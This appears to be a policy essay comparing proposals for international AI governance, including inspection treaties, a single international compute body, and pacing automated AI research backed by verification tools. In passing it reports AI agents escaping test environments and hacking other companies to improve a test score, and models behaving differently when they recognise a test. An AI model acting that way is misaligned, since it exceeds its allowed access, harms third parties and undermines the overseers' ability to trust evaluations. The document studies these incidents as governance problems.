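In a month, a developer could therefore train a model that requires a licence, using a data centre that doesn't require one. The developer would be breaking the rules, but the data centre would have no duty to report it. Trager and colleagues recognise the related risk that developers might split a training run between several small sites.

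Policing imports would also be difficult, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, whereas an aviation authority can see where a plane comes from. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also leave out military AI, because they expect arms control to be slow and don't want it to delay civilian rules. That is a sensible way to start, but it does little for a government that mainly fears a rival's military AI.

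| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the inspectors check | Developers and their models | Companies and data centres, under harmonised national rules | National regulators |
| Who does the checking | National safety institutes and accredited auditors | An international agency | An international organisation |
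| Consequence of failing | Development stops | No more advanced chips | Lost export markets, and possibly no advanced chips |
| China's part | Must be a member | Probably outside | Not needed at the start |

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield answers three objections to the comparison with the IAEA. One is that governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the leading states already see national security risks and that testing models will produce more evidence. Another is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it very successful. It now has 178 member states, and its safeguards grew from narrow guidelines for research and small power reactors into a system of intrusive inspections.

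The remaining objection is that AI is software and uranium is a physical material. Belfield answers that training a frontier model is a physical process, much like enriching uranium, because it takes scarce equipment and a lot of electricity. This is a good answer for training, but the comparison fails once the model is trained. Enriched uranium remains scarce and heavy, and a country that wants twice as much has to enrich twice as much. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and run them on far fewer chips than training required. A chip agreement that can stop a country from training a frontier model would therefore do little to stop it from using a stolen one.

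Inspectors can keep the same limit on fissile material for decades because physics determines how much a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

Private companies lead in AI, whereas nuclear weapons came out of state programmes, so inspections would expose trade secrets as well as national ones, and companies may resist. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. Trager and colleagues add that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. An AI auditor with full access might see training methods that are easy to remember and valuable to a competitor.

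This is why they would have national regulators do the inspecting. But if no foreigner examines an American model, other countries have to trust the American regulator, which defeats the purpose of verification. The more closely foreign inspectors look, the more secrets they could learn. None of the three proposals avoids this tradeoff.

The most serious difference between the NPT and an AI treaty may be the great powers' interests. The states with nuclear weapons all wanted to keep other countries from getting them, and the NPT let five of them keep their own. The most dangerous AI models will probably come from the United States and China, so an AI treaty would have to restrain the strongest states first. Cold War arms control is a closer but less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections, and Belfield notes that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on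 satellites and intelligence instead. Satellite images can show missile silos but not what an AI model is able to do.

### The network of safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give its central role to an existing network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments founded in 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the change reflected a "re-focus" on testing methods. Britain coordinates the network, which also includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China.

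The network's work so far is technical. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 it presented its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and meant for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, make results comparable and keep records. The network can't demand access to a model or stop a training run.

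Most of its members would need new domestic powers before they could do so. The British institute is a research directorate within a government department, and Scholefield and colleagues describe developers' reports to such institutes as voluntary. The European Union comes closest to what the treaty requires, because the European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market. But that power wouldn't stop a company in California from finishing the model and using it in-house.

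Common methods are still useful, and Belfield's plan starts with them. But its next step is for governments to turn them into binding standards, and the network has been moving towards measurement rather than regulation. In a statement on the network's discussions, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American member, wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". A national institute can reasonably do that, but it would be awkward for a body that had to decide whether an American company should stop work.

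In October 2026, scientists were still asking for something much weaker. Several organisations had disclosed that their models had escaped poorly secured test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 signatories called for an international body to standardise good practice and record such failures, but did not ask for it to have the power to pause development.

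### Deciding which risks are unacceptable

The treaty works only if auditors can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, so new legal powers alone would not be enough. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that auditors are far from being able to do this. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its own evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

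Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests harder tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

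Early safety cases rely on the same asymmetry. The British institute helped draft one for hacking, based on the claim that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and it wouldn't work for the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Developers would then have to show that a capable model won't misuse its abilities or that their safeguards will work, which is a question about alignment and much harder to test.

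Other industries can put a number on acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable data on how AI systems cause catastrophes.

Even with good estimates, someone would have to choose the limit. The researchers at MIRI consider a 10% chance of extinction far too high, and few people would disagree. At one in 1,000, a government whose companies lead the field might accept the risk for the profits and military advantages, while a country that would share the danger but few of the gains might not. The treaty would leave that choice to the safety institutes, though governments set up most of them to do research.

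## One international body that holds the chips and does the research

Several groups have proposed an international compute body, an organisation owned by multiple states that would hold frontier chips and do frontier research. Some would give it a monopoly on this research, which would leave inspectors with far fewer projects to judge. Others would have it compete with American and Chinese companies. People call both kinds a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so supporters of a "CERN for AI" may disagree about whether it should have a monopoly.

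### The main designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest monopoly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Any state could join. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs, and would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Researchers would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore.

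MAGIC's researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, which was the leading model at the time, and look for designs that are easier to understand and have known limits. They would make a design more capable only after proving it safe, and if they couldn't prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Members could share the resulting discoveries at almost no cost.

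*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) also gives MAGIC an emergency role. It would maintain a "kill switch" for halting training runs and withdrawing models from use, and officials would hold drills to see how long that took. MAGIC or a regulator it had certified would also oversee companies' smaller training runs, so MAGIC could be both the industry's regulator and the only frontier developer. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from a Canadian think tank, suggests three separate bodies: an agency to set standards and monitor them, a laboratory for joint research, and a council for political decisions. Separation seems wise, because a regulator with its own frontier project has a reason to be lenient with it.

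*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD. Work on transformative AI under human control would come last, once researchers had a science of measuring intelligence and designing safe systems. One reader suggested that GUARD should sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, to make the plan more acceptable to industry. Doing so would bring back some of the commercial pressure that the ban is meant to remove.

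Under a plan called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would control the running of models as well as their training. States would move most frontier chips to one or a few remote sites. They would use the finished models on the organisation's chips, for approved purposes and under constant monitoring. Later they would get some chips back, under quotas that could reflect population and need. Members would also hold remote off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30% of members could use.

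Belfield, who also proposed the international agency and chip agreement described earlier, would start with a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and AI companies. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, install them in the United States and train one model as a pilot. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. When the next generation arrived, the partnership would pass its older chips on to licensed companies. Private developers could still legally train a frontier model, but they might not be able to get the chips.

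Forethought, a research organisation, drafted a treaty based on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Countries would own shares in the AI project and vote in proportion to them. The founders would be the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the countries essential to making chips, apart from Taiwan. Taiwan, China and the European Union could join later.

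*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could build a frontier model together but not alone. Without advocating a monopoly, it aims to stop these countries from depending on American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers could cut off access or copy sensitive data.

| | MAGIC | IOCCR | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | Bridge-power partnership |
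|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Any state that signs | Willing states, ideally all the AI powers | The United States and democratic allies | The United States and allies; others may buy in | Mid-sized economies |
| Share of frontier chips | No figure | Most | First claim on each new generation, perhaps all of it | Enough for a monopoly on AGI | Whatever members can pool |
| Where the facilities are | One site in a neutral country | One or a few remote sites | The United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Mainly member states |
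| Who votes | No rule proposed | Members, with higher thresholds for stronger measures | The United States decides and consults allies | Shareholding states; the United States has 52% | Members govern collectively |
| May others train large models? | No, above 10^24 FLOP | No, above a threshold that falls over time | Yes, if they can get chips | Not AGI | Yes |
| Who receives the results | All signatories | Members, for approved uses | Participating states and companies | Members, with some benefits for cooperative outsiders | Members |

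### The case for a monopoly

A company that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a government that makes its companies wait may let another country take the lead. A monopoly would remove both pressures. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be less capable or less profitable, so those designs would tend to lose in an open market. A sole builder could still use them, and could pause development for a year without anyone overtaking it.

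Cheating would also be easier to recognise. If only the international body may have 20,000 advanced chips, inspectors who find that many in a company's data centre can identify a violation by counting them. They don't have to work out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or doing something harmless.

This works only if nobody else has a good reason to own a large cluster, and many companies now do, because they need the same chips to run finished models for their customers. MAGIC would leave the cloud companies in business, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. The IOCCR would avoid this problem by taking over that work too, but then every hospital or bank that used advanced AI would depend on one organisation's data centres.

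A shared facility would give safety researchers access to frontier models, letting them test their ideas on the systems they are worried about. Belfield points out that frontier training already costs more than universities can afford, so most researchers outside the large companies can't do it. The facility would also have plenty of people to recruit. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

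The case for such a body depends heavily on who joins. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If every country except the United States handed over all its chips, the body would have a quarter of the total and be one more competitor in the race. If every country except China joined, it would have up to 85% and a large lead, but Chinese developers would still be trying to catch up.

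Belfield expects China to stay outside and thinks the allies' lead would give them time to be careful. That depends on the size of the lead, which Scher and colleagues estimate may be only about six months. A partnership that controlled the chip supply might widen the lead, at least until China could make comparable chips.

Belfield uses seven criteria to compare projects run by companies, by one government, and by the United States with its allies. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and people who trust the US government less would probably rank the projects differently.

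Forethought thinks most of the benefit would come from having a monopoly and keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. But the note's author has since grown more hesitant, because AI systems that do AI research may speed up progress less than the author had expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. If both are true, there is less to gain from ending the race.

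### CERN and the Coal and Steel Community

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, partly because none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. CERN built its machines one after another, and each cost more than the last. Belfield would have governments fund computing clusters the same way, committing to a new one only after the previous one has worked. Each CERN member has one vote on its council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

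Unlike CERN, an international compute body could hardly publish everything, because its results would have great commercial and military value. MAGIC's scientists could go to prison for revealing them. CERN also never needed a monopoly, since American and Soviet physicists put nobody in danger by building their own accelerators.

Cost is also a weaker reason for the leading countries to cooperate on AI than it was for Europe's physicists. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Most countries would struggle to pay that every year, but American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. So bridge powers have the same reason to pool their money as CERN's founders did, but the United States doesn't. Airbus, the joint European aircraft maker set up to compete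 with America's Boeing, may be a better model for the bridge powers, since it now has a larger market share than Boeing.

The European Coal and Steel Community is a model for the IOCCR. In May 1950 the French government proposed putting French and German coal and steel, which both countries had needed to make weapons, under a common authority. Six countries signed the treaty eleven months later. The institutions opened in the summer of 1952, and the common market was working by 1953. The IAEA took much longer to develop its inspection rules.

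The Community's executive, the High Authority, could make decisions that were binding on companies and governments. National ministers had to approve some of the most important decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole executive. The IOCCR would have a similar structure so that it could act quickly while its members kept control of it.

But the High Authority regulated mines and steelworks without owning them. The IOCCR would take physical control of most of the chips and supervise the research done on them, which is a much larger transfer of power. The Community's members were also in an unusual position. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and it gained by replacing controls that applied only to Germany with ones that also applied to France. The United States, which protected all six countries, supported the plan, whereas no stronger power could push the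 United States and China to merge their AI projects.

Even these members kept some control. When the High Authority asked in 1959 for emergency powers to deal with a coal glut, the ministers refused. Governments would probably guard their control over AI more closely than they did their control over coal.

The closest precedent for a monopoly is the Baruch Plan of 1946, the main inspiration for *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which proposes another single laboratory. In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. China could make the same complaint about MAGIC if American companies kept their lead until the laboratory opened.

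### Would the exempted builder be any safer?

If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, one built by an international body would be as dangerous as one built by a company. Article I of MIRI's draft agreement therefore bars the signatory states themselves from developing superintelligence, although the draft foresees a joint project after a long halt. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) likewise oppose its development by any person, company or government, and compare it to nerve gas.

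How much a monopoly would help depends on what causes the failure. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through carelessness, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

With only one developer, the risk falls to 5%, or less if that developer is more careful than the others. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the method all five developers use has a hidden flaw. If it does, they would all fail together, so stopping four of them would leave the risk at 5%. A monopoly therefore protects against the most careless developer but does not reduce the risk from a mistake the whole field is making.

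Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC would stop if it couldn't prove its systems safe. Unlike a company, it could stop without falling behind competitors, because it would have none. But governments that had spent billions and closed down their own industries would still want results. They would also need a way to know whether the proof was sound, which is a problem for any frontier developer.

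The body's research could also create new dangers. One way to build a safer system is to get the same abilities from a smaller model, which has fewer parts that no one can understand. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such a technique leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. They propose that MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

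An organisation with most of the world's chips would also be the easiest place to start a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project's board set firm limits on the authority of AI systems in research, that oversight increase as these systems speed up the work, and that automated research be directed towards safety as well as capability. The board would have to enforce these limits on its own project, with no outside developer for comparison.

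Putting all the research in one place might slow safety work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. As an alternative, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but these would be harder to secure and control.

### Theft from a single site

A single international body would give spies an obvious target. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a large project can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The example only partly supports their argument, because the US government kept the bomb secret from the American public but not from the Soviet Union, the rival it worried about most. Belfield points to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who was one of several people spying on it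 for the Soviets.

Supporters can reply that the current arrangement is worse, because frontier models are spread across several companies, all of which fell short on RAND's security scale in 2024. Governments could protect one site much better than five. As with careless developers, the risk grows with the number of companies, since a thief needs only one with poor security. A theft from the international body might do more damage, though, because the body would have the best models and nobody else would have comparable ones to defend themselves with.

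Good security would also slow the research. At many government sites, staff work in small, windowless rooms and can't bring in their phones. Security officers examine their finances and may turn away anyone with close family in a rival country. Belfield expects rules like these to hurt recruitment and slow research at AI companies. Such rules would be even harder to apply in a body whose members include both the United States and China, because each would regard the other's scientists as a risk.

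Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could take part in the moratorium while only a few vetted scientists did the most advanced research. This would reduce the risk of leaks but leave most members unable to check what the laboratory was doing.

### Control by the host and the largest members

The country that hosts the chips could seize them. Hausenloy and colleagues chose Singapore as the host because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China. A small country is less likely to use the laboratory to dominate others, but it is also less able to stop a powerful country from taking the laboratory.

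Singapore may also be too small to supply enough electricity. Belfield estimates that the data centre for the largest training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, and all of Singapore uses between 6 and 7 gigawatts on average. A cautious laboratory might not need such large runs, but it would still need somewhere to house the chips it held.

In Belfield's partnership, the United States would both host the project and make the decisions. Allies who disagreed could complain or leave, and Belfield thinks the threat of leaving would keep the United States reasonable. This threat would be strongest at the beginning, when the project needed the allies' money and chip factories. An ally that withdrew after a few years would leave behind the chips it had helped pay for.

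Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding states. In one variant, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. The IOCCR's off-switches serve a similar purpose. These measures would make seizing the chips less useful to a host, but they wouldn't stop a host from secretly copying a finished model and running it on its own chips.

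A few members could also take over the body legally. Under Forethought's treaty, the United States would own 52% of the shares, enough to win every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. The other founders would own 15%, so together with the United States they would have just enough, at 67%.

Another 10% of the shares would go to all cooperative countries, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members and to companies. Companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would be:

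52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

The United States could then make the major decisions alone too, unless the treaty required two-thirds of all shares. A cap on how much companies could buy would prevent this. Forethought accepts that the treaty would give most of humanity too little say, but assumes that the United States is essential to the project and would refuse to join with less influence.

The IOCCR has the opposite weakness. If 30% of members can switch off the chips, a few powerful states can't force through a dangerous project, but a minority could use the threat of a shutdown to demand concessions.

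In response to the worry about concentrated power, Belfield argues that only four or five of the largest technology companies, and the developers they supply with computing power, can work at the frontier now. A joint project would reduce perhaps four projects to one, but several governments would have to debate its plans. It would also be hard for one leader to prepare a surprise attack in secret if allies had to go along with it. These are advantages over a project run by one government. It is less clear whether a joint project would be better than private companies under good regulation, because a government that misuses a joint project already has an army and a police force.

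Forethought's proposed voting rules are temporary. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The other countries could then ask for a larger share, but for up to five years before that, the United States would have had majority control of an organisation that owned AGI.

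## Preparing the means to slow down before agreeing to do so

A ban, an inspection treaty and a joint laboratory all require governments to accept limits that most of them don't yet want. Some researchers and AI company employees therefore want governments to build tools now that could slow AI development, and decide later whether to use them.

Most of these tools are for verification. When asked whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on one way to monitor data centres, cites his answer. A tool that could show what China was doing would remove that reason for doubt, though it would not settle the question for him.

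### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which later passed 1,300 signatories. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

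Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists some of the letter's senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By a rough count on the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is good evidence that many leading researchers are worried, but little evidence of what most employees think.

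A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt.

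Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks this was wise, because people could sign it without agreeing on how large the risks are or whether it is time to act. But the wording left others to work out what pacing would involve.

### How well the letter's claims hold up

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, took on that job in August 2026. It found three claims in the letter, none of which the signatories had backed with specific evidence:

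- frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development
- automating it would pose serious risks
- building the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks

IFP found support for the claim about automation. It cites the seven-month doubling in the length of tasks that agents can manage, and an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Given similar amounts of time (five to seven days), the company's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses a simple model to forecast that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

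It is much less clear that automation is making AI improve faster. Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Even full automation might only keep progress going at its current rate, because researchers could run short of computing power or find that each new discovery takes more effort. The evidence is weakest for a sudden acceleration, which is what most worries the signatories.

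IFP judges the risks plausible but hard to measure. AI could make biological attacks easier before anyone has built defences against them. Models could improve faster than companies' methods for controlling them, and the OpenAI incident shows that those methods already fail sometimes. A company that kept its best models for internal use could also gain great economic power. IFP calls this last risk speculative and supports it mainly with past cases of companies abusing their power.

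IFP says that whether pacing is the right response depends on the details. Slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. But if a crisis came and nobody had prepared, politicians might turn to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

### Pacing as an if-then rule

IFP's version of pacing would take effect only if AI research crossed a threshold. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work. That work could include running existing models for customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks, for instance by fixing insecure software.

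This approach lets people with different expectations support the same rule. Someone who thinks automated research will never speed up progress much would expect the rule to impose little burden, because nobody would cross the threshold. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments do something similar by agreeing on warning signs and on brakes they could enforce without trusting each other.

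The rule might slow AI very little. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under pacing than it does today. Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a large jump in hacking ability, and IFP mainly wants to prevent jumps like that from happening weekly or daily. People who think today's pace is already too fast would hardly consider this a slowdown.

IFP also leaves the US government to set the thresholds in guidelines, with advice from companies and other experts. Crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources, so they would still have to make a hard decision when they had the least time.

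Moving computing power from training to inference creates a further problem, because AI agents that do research also use inference. To tell whether a company had moved resources away from AI research, an inspector would need to know what its models were working on.

### The consortium, the testbeds and the data centre

IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Better tools could let governments restrict only the most dangerous work. Candidates include power meters that indicate what kind of work chips are doing, and spot checks that repeat a small part of a computation to see whether the result matches. None is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification.

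IFP therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, pay teams to build the tools, and advise diplomats on what the tools can do.

Researchers also need hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would ask AI and cloud companies to donate equipment for shared testbeds, where researchers could build verification devices, tamper with them and try to break them.

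These testbeds could later host a contest. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than one megawatt, run real AI workloads on it and make mock agreements with the other teams. Teams could win prizes by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. A contest is a good test of verification because a country that signed a real agreement would have strong reasons to cheat, and the people who build a device are unlikely to find all its weaknesses.

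Tools that work separately may not work together, or may make a data centre too slow or expensive. The consortium would therefore build a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify frontier workloads, and intelligence agencies would look for ways around the checks. IFP expects this to take several attempts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would go further. The countries in an agreement would install checking devices in their data centres. They would also set up a separate facility, which they had all verified, to analyse sensitive data without revealing it.

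Some of this work has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that checks computations by repeating them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says a company might one day prove, for example, that its chips are doing only inference, or that the model it uses for internal research has passed certain tests. The second proof would be more useful for pacing, since agents can do AI research using only inference. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed that a government-funded team attacks, and the team publishes its results even when the tools fail. Both firms would benefit from demand for verification, so the published failures will be more informative than the firms' own optimistic assessments.

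### Cold War precedents

Supporters of this approach often cite Project Vela, a US research programme for detecting nuclear tests. It began in 1959, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still negotiating a test ban. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty took effect that October, the same month the first Vela satellites went into orbit.

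The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty didn't ban underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from small earthquakes at a distance. Verifying a ban on them would have required inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year, the United States wanted at least seven, and they never agreed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* presents this as a lesson for AI, since negotiators left out the kind of test that needed intrusive inspection. Both countries then moved their testing underground. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if it limited only what was easy to check, such as large training runs, and companies shifted their efforts to something else.

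In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 the United States still hadn't ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. That year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists bring their own instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) say the experiment helped progress on arms control.

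The experiment shows that rivals can test verification tools together, even on very secret sites. It is weaker evidence for building tools before choosing limits, because the two countries had agreed on the limit 14 years earlier and knew what they wanted to measure. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, notes that AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes them harder to verify than nuclear explosions.

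### Research that both countries would trust

Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, still thinks the right order of events is the one from the Cold War, when the two sides verified each other's promises without waiting to trust each other. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to do the same for AI.

The most developed joint effort is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. The paper explains how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check. It presents three approaches as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

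Inspectors could check compliance by visiting a data centre and examining its records. A company could use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran a computation as promised, without revealing the model's weights or data. A power meter or network device installed in the data centre could monitor it all the time. Combining these methods would make the checks harder to fool, since a company that falsified its records would also have to falsify the meter readings.

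Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They think any practical arrangement will need more research and testing, as well as help from public authorities and industry. Dong wants independent groups to be able to repeat the tests, and wants checks that don't expose trade secrets. These conditions matter because a monitoring device could also be used for spying. China would worry about what else a device designed only by American engineers was recording, while the United States would worry that Chinese engineers knew how to fool a device they had designed alone. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union reduced this problem by each using their own instruments, and IFP's contest would let each team attack the others' tools.

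The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a more modest proposal, "AI safety in parallel". It considers a binding agreement with real force unlikely for now, so it suggests that each country work on safety separately.

Other parts of IFP's plan could make cooperation harder. IFP wants tighter American export controls, which it thinks could raise the US advantage in computing power over China from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. It also estimates that, in the best case, American policies could extend the US lead in AI models from eight months to over two years. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful and the government more bargaining power. But Chinese officials may not want to design verification tools with a government that is trying to hold their companies back. Dong already complains that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of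 industrial policy.

### Whether there is time to prepare

For supporters of a halt, the danger is that governments spend years on preparation while the thing they might want to stop becomes harder to stop. IFP's own figures support this worry. It says the efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 20 months after the letter. Over 20 months, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of:

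10^(20/12) ≈ 46

A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take about 2 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s could train it in less than six weeks, compared with about five years today. Tools designed to monitor large data centres might therefore arrive after smaller data centres had become dangerous.

The usual reply is that a halt needs verification too. Even Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, would have the two governments start tracking chips before negotiating limits. Governments could also sign an agreement before the new tools were ready, and IFP expects that intelligence agencies would then do much of the checking. These are good reasons to start building the tools, but governments could still use the preparations as an excuse to put off a decision. IFP would have the consortium set dates for finishing the tools, but proposes no date for deciding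 whether to use them.

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for a different reason. He was glad it existed but thought the signatories should have said that society may need to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. He doubts that better security and oversight would help much once AI systems begin to improve themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with Soares's wording but thinks many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that used it.

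### Whether governments would use the tools anyway

Opponents worry that preparing to slow AI down will make a slowdown more likely. Mowshowitz reports that some of them call even the groundwork for an agreement "international tyranny", a complaint he gives little attention. A stronger version of the complaint is that restrictions become more tempting when they are easy to enforce, and that a government that can see what every large data centre is doing could use that information to help favoured companies or watch its critics.

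To limit this danger, IFP says that policies should not create a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. It also favours tools that reveal as little as possible. One idea is an AI inspector that examines a company's private data, reports only whether the company broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Supporters can also point out that governments already restrict AI without such tools. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials had found it had similar abilities. With better ways to check how companies were using these models, officials might have been able to restrict only the dangerous uses. But these events also suggest that opponents are right to expect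 governments to use whatever powers they have. A device that reveals very little protects companies only as long as nobody can order its makers to change it, so laws would also need to limit who may use the tools and for what.

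## The case against a binding global regime

The arguments against a binding agreement are not all consistent with one another. American officials who want to win the AI race expect AI to decide which country is strongest, while researchers who favour resilience expect its effects to arrive gradually. Other opponents worry less about AI than about the people who would control it, so an answer that satisfies one group may not satisfy the others.

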